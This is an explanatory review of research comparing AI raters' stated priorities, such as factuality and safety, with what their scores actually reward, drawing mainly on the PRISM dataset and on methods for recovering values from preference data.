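# What raters say they want from AI assistants, what their ratings reward, and whether the gap differs between groups

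## What is being compared?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by asking people to rate several responses, then adjusting the assistant to produce more like the ones that scored well. These raters can also say what they want from an assistant, such as accuracy, honesty, creativity or safety. What a person says they want often differs from what their ratings favour, though the size of the gap depends a lot on how researchers measure it. There is much less evidence on whether the gap varies with age, gender, country, culture or experience with AI.

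### How judgements train an assistant

A rater is anyone who scores or compares AI responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two or more responses to the same prompt and either picks the best one or scores each. Developers use many such judgements to fit a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which response people will prefer. They train it to give each response a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts how often raters choose one response over the other. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to produce responses like the higher-scoring ones. People never read most of these responses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on raters' comparisons.

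Raters don't have to explain their scores in this procedure. If longer answers get higher scores, the reward model will learn that pattern even if no rater would have asked for them, along with everything else that predicts a high score.

Training on a constitution starts from statements instead of ratings. A constitution is a written list of principles that an AI system is trained or told to follow. Developers can place the list in front of every conversation as a standing instruction, or have an AI model judge responses against the principles and use its verdicts where RLHF would use human ratings. Either way, somebody has to state what makes a response good. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both statements and ratings from the same people so that the data could serve either method. They were following the social scientist's principle of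 asking people and also observing them.

### One rater, four answers

Ana, an invented rater, puts the importance of factuality at 95 out of 100 before she sees any responses, higher than anything else on the list. That number is her stated priority for factuality, which is an attribute, a quality that a survey names. Ana then asks when and why the Berlin Wall fell, and scores four answers.

| Answer | Length | Dates | Ana's score |
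|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 words | all correct | 55 |
| B | 40 words | one wrong | 50 |
| C | 120 words | all correct | 85 |
| D | 120 words | one wrong | 80 |

Ana's rating of an answer falls by 5 points if it has a wrong date and rises by 30 if it is 80 words longer. These numbers are weights, which measure how much a rating changes when a feature of the response (a measurable property of its text) increases by a fixed amount. Ana's revealed preference, in the loose sense common in AI research, is for whatever tends to raise her scores over many judgements. This is little evidence, but it suggests that length, which nobody asked her about, affects her scores much more than accuracy, which she said mattered most. The stated-revealed gap is the mismatch between her stated priorities and her weights.

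Four answers are far too few to pin down anyone's weights, and real answers never differ this neatly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimate weights from thousands of scores at once, with a regression of this form:

score = conversation baseline + (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + … + model effect + position effect + error

The baseline accounts for whatever the responses in one conversation have in common, such as a hard question or a generous rater. The model effect accounts for the general appeal of the AI model that wrote the response, and the position effect accounts for the response's place on the screen. Each feature is measured in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. A weight of 5 on length therefore means that an answer one standard deviation longer than another scores 5 points higher, if the two are alike on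 everything else in the regression. This is still an association, because longer answers may also be better in ways that none of the listed features capture.

Researchers compare raters with each other because an importance of 95 and a weight of 5 are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Suppose a second rater, Tomas, gives factuality an importance of 60 but takes 20 points off for a wrong date. The first rater claims to care more about facts than Tomas does, yet rewards them less. Chen and colleagues count statements and ratings as aligned when raters who give an attribute more importance also reward higher measured values of it more strongly.

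The comparison therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure the attribute. In the survey that most of this research uses, the item for factuality is "factual and informative", so Ana could fairly reply that the longer answers informed her better.

### Why a rating is not quite a revealed preference

Economists use "revealed preference" in a stricter sense, to mean a set of assumptions that lets an observer infer what people prefer from what they choose. Kirk and colleagues avoid the phrase for that reason and call their ratings "contextual preferences". *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the economist's sense, in which subjects wrote instructions for an AI agent and also made a series of choices between two lotteries. Picking one lottery meant giving up the other, whereas a rater using a slider can give four scores of 90 in a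 row without giving anything up.

Scores have other weaknesses, several of which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. Two raters who like a response equally may give it different scores, such as 70 and 50. Raters may also invent a preference on the spot because they have to give a number on the slider. A high score did have one consequence in this study, because the top-scoring model continued the conversation. But this meant a rater might favour an offensive model because it was more fun to talk to. In hindsight, Kirk and colleagues would have considered having raters rank the responses or say how much money they would pay for one.

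Some scores may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives examples from the same data: scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a stock greeting in reply to "Hello", and a score of 91 for a non-answer. The paper distinguishes these from cases where raters could reasonably disagree, such as when a model suggests moving on from the subject of slavery. The distribution of scores also suggests that some reflect no preference. Kirk and colleagues found clusters at 1, 50 and 100, and the slider stays at 50 if nobody moves it.

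Despite these problems, ratings are still useful, since a pattern that holds over thousands of scores is unlikely to come from inattention alone. But they are no better evidence of what people "really" want than people's statements are, so a gap between the two doesn't show which one a developer should believe.

### PRISM, the main dataset

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first to link people's ratings of AI responses to the same people's detailed survey answers, which is why later work on the gap keeps using it.

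The study began with a survey of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They gave their age, gender, education and country, described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and reported how familiar they were with language models. They also wrote a few sentences telling an imagined AI how to behave in any task, which Kirk and colleagues liken to a constitution. Each rater then used sliders to respond to statements beginning "It is important that an AI language model...". The sliders ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the software recorded each position as a number from 0 to 100 without showing it to the rater.

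| Attribute | How the statement went on |
|---|---|
| Factuality | produces factual and informative responses |
| Helpfulness | produces responses that are helpful and relevant to my requests |
| Fluency | produces responses that are well-written and coherent |
| Safety | produces responses that are safe and do not risk harm |
| Diversity | summarises multiple viewpoints or different worldviews |
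| Creativity | produces responses that are creative and inspiring |
| Values | reflects my values or cultural perspectives |

An eighth item, on personalisation, appeared only in the survey, because the models in the study did not adapt to individual users. Neither honesty nor length has its own item.

Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to talk to AI models. Each was supposed to have six conversations, with two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two versions of each reply for the rater to score in the same way. This produced 8,011 conversations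 and 68,371 scored responses.

After each conversation, raters returned to the opening answer they had scored highest. They rated how well it had performed on the seven attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it over the others, then commented in their own words on the whole conversation. For each rater, PRISM therefore records how important they consider factuality in general, how factual they judged a particular answer to be, and how much factuality mattered in choosing it, as well as the scores they gave.

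The sample is broad for this field but lopsided. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid online studies, and required fluent English; about 99% of the text is in English. They matched samples in the United States and the United Kingdom to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. This gave two usable national samples but tilted the whole sample towards two Western countries, where 42% of the raters were born. Among all raters, 65% are White, half are under 35, and 59% have a university degree.

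PRISM's regional labels can mislead because some groups come mostly from one country. Of the 50 raters born in the Middle East, 47 came from Israel, and of the 118 born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa. Only 60 raters came from all of Asia. A result for "African raters" is therefore largely a result for English-speaking South Africans who do online studies for money. Raters also chose their own topics, which tended to differ between groups (older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel), so a difference in scores between groups can arise from what they asked about.

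The models in PRISM include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all more than three years old by October 2026, so the dataset cannot settle whether raters would reward the same things in today's answers. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within about 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the scores, but most of the models went over. The average response was 89 words long and the median was 71. Length therefore varied enough for later researchers to study its effect, but mostly between a few sentences and a long paragraph. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about whether people reward answers that run to several pages.

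Each rater also provides little data. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, raters scored about 21 opening responses each, across a median of six conversations. That is enough to estimate weights for a large group but very little for estimating Ana's.

### Three questions about groups

Groups can differ in what they say they want. For example, raters over 55 might rate safety as more important than raters under 25 do. A survey is enough to show this difference, without any scoring of responses.

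Groups of raters can also differ in what their ratings reward. Evidence of this has to come from the ratings themselves, not from survey answers. For example, older raters' scores might rise more than younger raters' scores when a response includes a warning.

The remaining possibility is that statements match ratings better in one group than in another. This depends on how statements and ratings vary together across the people within each group, so group averages can't show it. Four more invented raters illustrate this.

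| Rater | Stated importance of factuality | Points taken off for a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, first | 90 | 20 |
| Younger, second | 50 | 4 |
| Older, first | 90 | 4 |
| Older, second | 50 | 20 |

The younger pair and the older pair both give factuality an average importance of 70, and both take off an average of 12 points for a wrong date. On average, then, the two age groups match in what they say they want and in what they reward. But among the younger two, the person who claims to care more about facts takes off more points for the error, while among the older two, that person takes off fewer.

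A group's stated preferences can also differ from its ratings even when its members know their own preferences as well as anyone else does. Suppose one study finds that older people call safety more important, and another finds that their scores favour cautious answers no more than anyone else's do. The older raters may place every slider further to the right, and those among them who care most about safety may still reward it most.

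To test properly whether the match between raters' stated preferences and their ratings differs between groups, researchers need survey answers and ratings from the same people, and enough people in each group to compare a noisy relationship. PRISM has the linked data, but some of its groups contain only a few dozen raters. Researchers have hardly tested this question, and Chen and colleagues directly compared the match only between raters with more and less experience of language models.

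## What do people say they want, and do groups say different things?

Nearly all of PRISM's raters say an AI's answers should be factual, helpful and well written. They agree much less about what else they want, and many do not want an AI to reflect their own values. What raters ask for differs somewhat by group, mainly by gender and education, but most of the differences are small and many could be due to chance.

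### What the sliders show

Kirk and colleagues found average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 on the sliders for factuality, helpfulness and fluency, with standard deviations between 14 and 16. The slider on whether an AI should reflect the rater's own values or cultural perspectives averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Its scores were close to normally distributed, which would put over 40% of raters below the midpoint, on the side of disagreement. Raters also disagreed about the importance of creativity and of presenting several viewpoints.

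The factuality slider stops at 100, so a rater who cares about facts far more than average can score only about 12 points above the average. Most scores therefore cluster near the top (a ceiling effect), and small errors in placing the slider account for more of the differences between raters. If raters typically missed their intended position by 10 points (an invented figure), those errors would have a variance of 10² = 100. That would be 44% of the total variance in factuality scores (about 15² = 225), but only 15% of the total variance in values scores (26² = 676).

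This much noise limits what we can learn by comparing the sliders with ratings. Under the same assumption, the factuality slider could correlate with any other measure at no more than about 0.75 (the square root of 125/225), and the values slider at no more than 0.92. If raters who call factuality more important turn out not to reward it more in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, one possible reason is that the slider barely distinguishes between raters.

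Like the sliders for scoring responses, these let raters put everything near the top without trading one quality off against another. The scores also tend to be correlated. Raters who gave high importance to creativity also tended to give it to values and personalisation, while factuality, fluency and helpfulness formed a second cluster. The eight sliders therefore provide much less information about a person than eight independent measures would.

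Raters could use a box beside the sliders to add anything the list had missed, and 332 did. Some wanted opposite things. One asked for sensitivity to indigenous views and another for Western cultural norms. Some wanted an AI that sounds human, and others wanted one that doesn't pretend to be human. Several asked for short or concise answers. Kirk and colleagues' summary of the common themes includes no request for longer ones, which is relevant because length matters in the ratings.

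### What raters asked for in their own words

Before using the sliders, raters wrote their few sentences of instructions to an imagined AI without seeing a list of attributes. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 instructions into categories. They started from ValueCompass, a list of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and added categories for human-like behaviour and for seeking a relationship with the user. One coder read every instruction and marked whether the writer requested each value, rejected it, had mixed or unclear views, or did not mention it. A second coder independently coded a tenth of the instructions, and a language model coded all of them.

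The coders often disagreed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two human coders, measured by kappa, was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two coders agree on 70% of instructions, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 85%. Kappa between the first coder and the language model was 0.51 across the full set, but this is weaker support because the coder had already seen the model's results. The model assigned categories more freely, so its counts were higher, but nine of its ten most frequent categories matched the coder's. The order of the categories is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

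| What raters requested | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness (accurate, verifiable facts) | 49% |
| Kindness and support | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety (keeping people from harm) | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 19% |
| Careful reasoning | 18% |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 12% |
| Fairness and equal treatment | 12% |
| Understanding different perspectives | 10% |
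| Honesty | 9% |
| Human-like behaviour | 9% |
| Creativity | 9% |
| Guardrails and moderation | 7% |

About half of the raters did not ask for truthfulness, though nearly all of them rated factuality as important a few minutes later. The typical instruction is only 40 words long, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read these texts as what came to mind first. People may have left out qualities they cared about but took for granted. The raters were also writing in late 2023, when news stories about chatbots inventing facts may have made accuracy easier to think of. The question gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of different contexts, which probably prompted some of the requests for an AI that adapts. So although only 9% of raters mentioned creativity, that is weak evidence about how much they value it.

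The figure for honesty is even harder to interpret. The coding scheme defines truthfulness as relying on "accurate, verifiable facts" and honesty as being "truthful in words and actions", and a short instruction to "tell the truth" could fit either. Most people would call admitting uncertainty a form of honesty, but the coders counted many requests for it under careful reasoning and being easy to understand, so the 9% is probably too low. When raters described their own values elsewhere in the survey, honesty was among the most common. Perhaps people see honesty as a virtue in friends and factual accuracy as what they need from software, but these categories can't confirm that.

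### One word for several kinds of truth

Most raters who wanted truth wrote little more than "factual", "accurate" or "correct". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted the AI to gather all sides of a question and let them decide. Others wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group named processes such as peer review and fact-checking. Others wanted the truth even when it is unpopular, and objected to political correctness or censorship getting in its way.

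These requests can conflict. Suppose someone asks whether their town should add fluoride to its water. An answer that reports health authorities' conclusions, with references, would suit a rater who wants expert consensus. A rater who asked for all sides might find the same answer one-sided, and one who distrusts official opinion might call it censored. All three could have put the factuality slider at 95. The common request to admit uncertainty is easier to combine with the rest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these views of truth but don't count how many raters hold each, so it is unclear whether the conflicts involve most of the 49% or a small part of it.

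Researchers can reduce this vagueness by asking people about particular responses. OpenAI did this for CoVal, a dataset in which people ranked several responses to each prompt, then proposed and rated criteria for what a good response should do or avoid. OpenAI warns that the criteria vary with the prompts and the population.

People in different countries can also use the same word to mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, a 2025 study of people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. People in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible, but those in Nigeria meant good output, while those in Germany and Japan meant personalisation. A survey that asked only how important accessibility is could have missed this difference.

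### Open disagreement about human-like behaviour and guardrails

Raters disagreed on some questions, such as whether an AI should behave like a human. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 asked for it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed or unclear views. Most supporters wanted warmth or natural conversation, and some wanted emotional support. A few knew it would be an act, including one who wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few feared that it would replace human relationships.

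Raters were less evenly divided over guardrails, the rules and refusals that limit what an AI will say. Of the 162 who mentioned them, 106 were in favour, 38 were against and 18 had mixed or unclear views. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, and opponents objected to what they saw as censorship or to answers softened to avoid giving offence. Raters with mixed views often had practical complaints, such as an AI flagging their own fiction as harmful, and many wanted a warning they could override instead of a refusal.

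Raters agreed much more on whether an AI should try to influence its users. About 18% objected to this, including those who asked for an unbiased AI, and almost nobody wanted it. But some of the objectors complained that models rely on data from Western countries, while others complained of a "woke" or liberal slant. An answer that one of these raters considers neutral could therefore look biased to another.

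Many of the instructions were conditional, and an importance slider cannot record the conditions. For example, raters wrote that an AI should never sound human unless asked to, or should avoid abusive language unless a user explicitly asks for it.

### How requests differ between groups

Kirk and colleagues give the slider results for the sample as a whole. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran 16 regressions to look for differences between groups in the written instructions. The basic version estimates how many percentage points more or less likely members of a group were to make a given request, holding their other characteristics constant. These characteristics include age, gender, education, employment, cultural region, command of English, and familiarity with and use of language models. They had no hypotheses in advance and call the exercise exploratory.

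The table below gives the main reported differences, with values from the appendix. The 95% interval is the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well.

| Group | Request | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Kindness and support | −12 | −17 to −8 |
| Men | Politeness | −6 | −11 to −1 |
| Men | Creativity | −4 | −8 to −1 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | +11 | 3 to 18 |
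| Graduate or professional degree | Careful reasoning | +11 | 5 to 18 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Different perspectives | +6 | 2 to 11 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Kindness and support | −9 | −16 to −3 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −9 | −16 to −3 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13 | −23 to −3 |
| Germanic Europe | Careful reasoning | +24 | 13 to 35 |
| Nordic countries | Adapting to the user or situation | +19 | 9 to 29 |

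Only 23% of people asked for kindness, so the gap between men and other raters is large by comparison. Since men make up about half the sample, roughly 17% of men asked for it and 29% of everyone else did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale connect this gap to the idea that men learn to communicate to get things done and women to maintain relationships. The result fits that idea but does not test it. Their paper does not explain most of the regional differences.

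Age made little difference, and the results show no consistent trend from younger to older raters. Raters aged 65 and over were about as likely as those aged 18 to 24 to ask for safety (an estimated difference of −1 point), though the interval runs from −16 to +14, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. The oldest group was 14 points less likely than the youngest to object to an AI influencing its users (interval −27 to −1), and those aged 25 to 34 were 5 points more likely than others to ask for an AI that adapts. People can evidently differ in how much they like AI while asking for similar things from it. A 2025 survey of 20 countries, cited by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, found that younger people, men and the better educated have more positive attitudes to AI.

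Raters who called themselves very familiar with language models asked for truthfulness, the most common request, about as often as others did (a difference of −2 points, with an interval from −9 to +4). But among the 144 raters who clearly took a side on guardrails, those who were very familiar with language models were 24 points less likely to favour them (with an interval from −46 to −3). Men were also less likely to favour guardrails, by 26 points if mixed views are counted as opposition and by 21 if they are left out, though the second difference narrowly misses statistical significance. With so few raters, these estimates could easily change in a new sample.

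### How many of these differences are real?

When there is no real difference, about one in twenty comparisons will still have a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the 536 comparisons in the appendix, 46 fall below that threshold, and about 27 would be expected to do so by chance alone. More than half of the 46 could therefore be false positives, and the tables don't show which ones.

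Even that estimate may be generous. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first used a method called LASSO to select the groups that helped predict a request, and merged the rest into one comparison group. They then ran the regressions on the same data. Groups that stand out by chance are more likely to be selected this way, so their p-values come out too low.

Some of this evidence is thin, including two of the regional results. The main text reports that raters from Central and Eastern Europe were significantly more likely to ask for an AI that adapts, and that raters from Sub-Saharan Africa were significantly less likely to ask for different perspectives. In the appendix, both results have a p-value of 0.051, just over the 0.05 threshold for significance.

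A stricter threshold gives a better idea of which differences to take seriously. Six comparisons have a p-value below 0.001, where chance would produce about half of one. They include four from the table:

- men asking less for kindness
- graduates asking more for careful reasoning
- raters from Germanic Europe asking more for careful reasoning
- Nordic raters asking more for an AI that adapts

Native English speakers were 10 points more likely to object to an AI influencing users. People who declined to give their employment status were 38 points more likely to ask for kindness, but this difference may not be meaningful despite its very low p-value.

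The difference between men and other raters on kindness is the most secure, at about five times its standard error, but its size depends on what the first coder counted as kindness. The two human coders disagreed more on this category and on adapting to the user than on most others, because each consistently applied a different definition. Random coding errors would tend to hide a gender difference, but a consistently narrower definition, such as one that excluded simple requests to be "friendly", might make it larger or smaller.

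The length of people's answers may also affect the results, because someone who writes more has more chances to make any given request, and the regressions do not account for this. If graduates wrote longer instructions, that could partly explain why they asked more often for truthfulness, careful reasoning and different perspectives. But they also asked less often for kindness and politeness, which length could not explain and which suggests a real difference in emphasis.

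All of these are differences in what people thought to mention, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that they might disappear if researchers asked about each quality directly. A man who never thought to ask for a friendly AI may still rate friendliness as very important on a slider. Sliders would solve that problem but bring back the ceiling effect, and groups may also differ in how readily they push a slider to the end.

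## How are the values behind ratings recovered?

Ratings come without explanations, so researchers infer the reasons from what high-scoring responses have in common. They can estimate weights for features chosen in advance, have a language model write principles that fit raters' choices, score responses on a fixed list of traits, or let an algorithm find the features. These methods can find real patterns in ratings, but none of them can show by itself why a rater preferred one response to another.

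### Regression on features

Regression estimates how much each measured feature adds to a response's score, compared with other responses to the same prompt.

Ana's four answers covered every combination of length and accuracy, so subtraction was enough to find her weights. Real responses usually don't cover every combination. Suppose another invented rater asks how to cut a heating bill and scores four responses.

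| Response | Length | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 words | 0 | 47 |
| Q | 60 words | 2 | 61 |
| R | 80 words | 1 | 60 |
| S | 100 words | 3 | 74 |

A researcher who measured only length would find that ten extra words go with 4 extra points. But the longer responses also tend to contain more examples, and two comparisons separate the features. S is 60 words longer than P, has three more examples and scores 27 points higher. Q is 20 words shorter than R, has one more example and scores 1 point higher. Counting length in tens of words, this gives two equations:

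(6 × length weight) + (3 × example weight) = 27

(−2 × length weight) + (1 × example weight) = 1

The only weights that fit these invented scores exactly are 2 points for every ten words and 5 points for every example. Half of the points that seemed to come from length came from the examples. Real scores never fit exactly, so regression picks the weights whose predictions have the smallest total squared error.

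The effects of length and examples can be separated only because the number of examples in Q and R doesn't rise in step with length. Suppose instead that Q had one example and R had two, and that the scores were 47, 56, 65 and 74. Each response would then be 20 words longer than the last, with one more example and 9 more points. These scores would perfectly fit a rater who cared only about length, only about examples, or about both. Features in real data are rarely this closely correlated, but the stronger the correlation, the less certain their separate weights become. Weights can also be misleading when a feature isn't measured. If responses with examples are also friendlier, but friendliness isn't measured, the weight for examples will include some of the reward for friendliness.

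Many datasets record only which of two responses a rater chose. The standard method for these is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward models. It multiplies each difference between the responses by a weight, adds up the results to get a total d, and turns d into a probability:

probability of choosing the first response = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a total of 1 gives 73%, and a total of 2 gives 88%.

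Reward models apply this formula to thousands of features, which are the numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains that this is a problem because the standard model treats meaningful and irrelevant differences as equally plausible reasons for a choice. For example, a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes the small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and the model treats that as just as plausible a reason. To narrow down in advance what people might care about, the researchers had a language model propose ten meaningful dimensions for moral dilemmas, such as privacy, and ten for films, such as emotional depth. In two experiments with about 450 people each, a model limited to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one limited to random dimensions.

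A single weight also implies that every extra unit is worth the same, but going from 40 words to 80 may help a response while going from 400 to 800 hurts it. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming preferences are linear can seriously mislead researchers about which criteria matter most. Its alternative method assumes only that more of a criterion never lowers the evaluation. This assumption suits accuracy better than length, since a response can be too long.

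Raters may not have stable weights for the qualities they judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, raters may judge it by whichever quality stands out. A quality's weight, averaged over many such scores, would partly measure how often that quality stood out.

Estimating one person's weights is even harder. A typical PRISM rater gives about 21 opening scores across six conversations. Estimating a baseline for each conversation uses up six of these, which leaves only about 15 independent pieces of information for estimating the weights on all the features.

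### Inverse constitutional AI

Regression can't find a preference for something the researcher didn't think to measure. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model suggest the explanations instead. The method reverses constitutional training, starting with people's judgements and looking for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. It has five steps:

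1. A language model reads a pair of responses and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for each pair.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant.
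5. The program compares these verdicts with the raters' choices. It drops principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

Suppose a principle applies to 40 of 100 pairs and matches the rater's choice in 26 of them. Its accuracy is 65%, and its net score (matches minus mismatches) is 26 − 14 = 12. A narrower principle that applies to 12 pairs and matches the rater's choice in 11 has an accuracy of 92%, but it ranks lower because its net score is 10.

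To test the finished constitution, a language model reads it and predicts the raters' choices, preferably on pairs that weren't used to write it. A high share of correct predictions may owe little to the constitution, because language models already tend to choose the same responses as people. Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each judged by four people. GPT-4o predicted the majority's choices about as well without a constitution as with one. When the researchers reversed all the choices, GPT-4o on its own agreed with only 27% of them, but with a constitution extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% on new pairs. The extracted principles therefore contained information about the choices.

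The method can also overfit very small datasets. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two individuals from 9 and 12 choices, and for two groups of PRISM raters from 30 and 80 pairs, and held out no pairs for testing. A principle that picks responses at random has about a 2% chance of matching at least 8 of 9 choices. If a language model proposed a hundred such principles, about two would appear to describe the person well.

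### What a constitution leaves open

A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose a constitution has three principles, which favour brevity, politeness and specific examples. If one response is shorter and more polite and another gives more specific examples, counting principles favours the first by two to one, but a judge who cares most about specific examples would choose the second.

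Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying each constitution to new pairs of responses, using PRISM and two other datasets with six language models. In one, a language model read the whole list of principles and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the response with the most votes won. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. The language model matched 64.5% of the raters' choices and the majority vote matched 60.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences, in which case the principles don't fully explain its predictions.

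Rewriting weak principles, using examples of where each had succeeded and failed, raised the majority vote's figure to 64.6%, close to the language model's new 65.5%. The two procedures then agreed 78% of the time. So vague or narrow wording caused part of the original difference, but better wording didn't remove the disagreement.

Language models can also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they favoured the same response 72% of the time. A single model, run twice, agreed with itself about 81% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. This is a particular problem for a word like "honest", because one model might favour the response that admits uncertainty and another the one with correct facts. Researchers who compare an extracted principle about honesty with what raters said about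 honesty also need to know how the model interpreted the word.

Very different constitutions can fit the same choices. Clifford and colleagues extracted one constitution from PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o mini. On 400 test pairs, the DeepSeek version matched 65.7% of choices and the GPT-4o mini version matched 66.0%. The leading principles in the DeepSeek version include understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while those in the GPT-4o mini version include inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Someone who saw only one of these lists could misjudge how well the data supports it.

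Some of the principles are also too specific to describe a general preference. One in the GPT-4o mini list, which probably came from a single conversation, favours responses that avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures". In one AlpacaEval run, the 30 selected principles averaged 88% accuracy on the pairs used to select them, but only 59% on new pairs.

### Scoring a fixed list of traits

Datasets are hard to compare when the list of traits changes from one run to the next, so Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, wrote a standard list of 40 traits. These include being more verbose, more polite, more factually correct and more willing to admit uncertainty. For each pair of responses and each trait, a language model labels which response shows more of the trait, or that neither does. The researchers then compare these labels with the raters' choices.

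They combine how often a trait applies with how well it matches the choices:

strength = kappa × share of pairs where the trait applies

Kappa again corrects for agreement by chance. The program shuffles the responses, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa simplifies to twice the agreement rate minus 1. If a trait applies to 60% of pairs and raters choose the response with more of it in 70% of those, kappa is 0.4 and strength is 0.24. A negative strength means raters tend to choose the response with less of the trait.

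This measure makes strong preferences about rare traits look weak. Suppose only 5% of pairs contain a refusal, and raters choose the refusing response in just 10% of those. Kappa is −0.8, a strong dislike, but strength is only −0.04. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two AI models' responses, strength was −0.05 for refusing, 0.17 for more structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity. These numbers describe how much of users' choices each trait accounts for across the whole dataset, so they don't show that users care more about headings than about getting an answer.

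Factual correctness had a strength of 0.11 on the same data, but part of that could come from raters liking longer responses rather than accurate ones. The language model tended to mark longer, better formatted and more confident responses as more factual, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may exaggerate these links. They also compare each trait with the choices separately, without adjusting for the others.

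The researchers checked the language model's decisions on 101 pairs of responses against those of two of the paper's authors. Where the people and the model both thought a trait applied, they picked the same response as more verbose 95% of the time. For factual correctness they agreed only 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding once per pair, the cheaper setup used for the main results. GPT-5 mini reached 96% agreement on factual correctness when several of its votes had to be unanimous. The low agreement can therefore be avoided, but it affects the published figure for factual correctness, the trait that raters most often ask for.

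A fixed list of traits also can't show a preference that isn't on it. Users of the toolkit can add traits, including ones generated with inverse constitutional AI, but this makes results harder to compare between studies.

### Learning features without a list

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to find the features before any language model describes them. They first turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to express these differences using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. None of these steps uses information about which response anyone preferred.

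Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if that model's labels don't match the feature's numerical values. They then run a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate how each remaining feature changes the chance that raters choose a response. They hold the difference in length constant so that a feature doesn't seem to affect raters' choices only because it appears in longer responses.

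Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The descriptions leave out the rest of what predicts people's choices. Still, the method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI. On a selection of Chatbot Arena data, refusing had the largest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. This is consistent with the small strength score for refusals in *Feedback Forensics*, because that score is scaled down for rare features and the percentage-point figure isn't.

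A serious limitation of the method is that it can detect a preference for specific, confident answers but is unlikely to detect a preference for true ones. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

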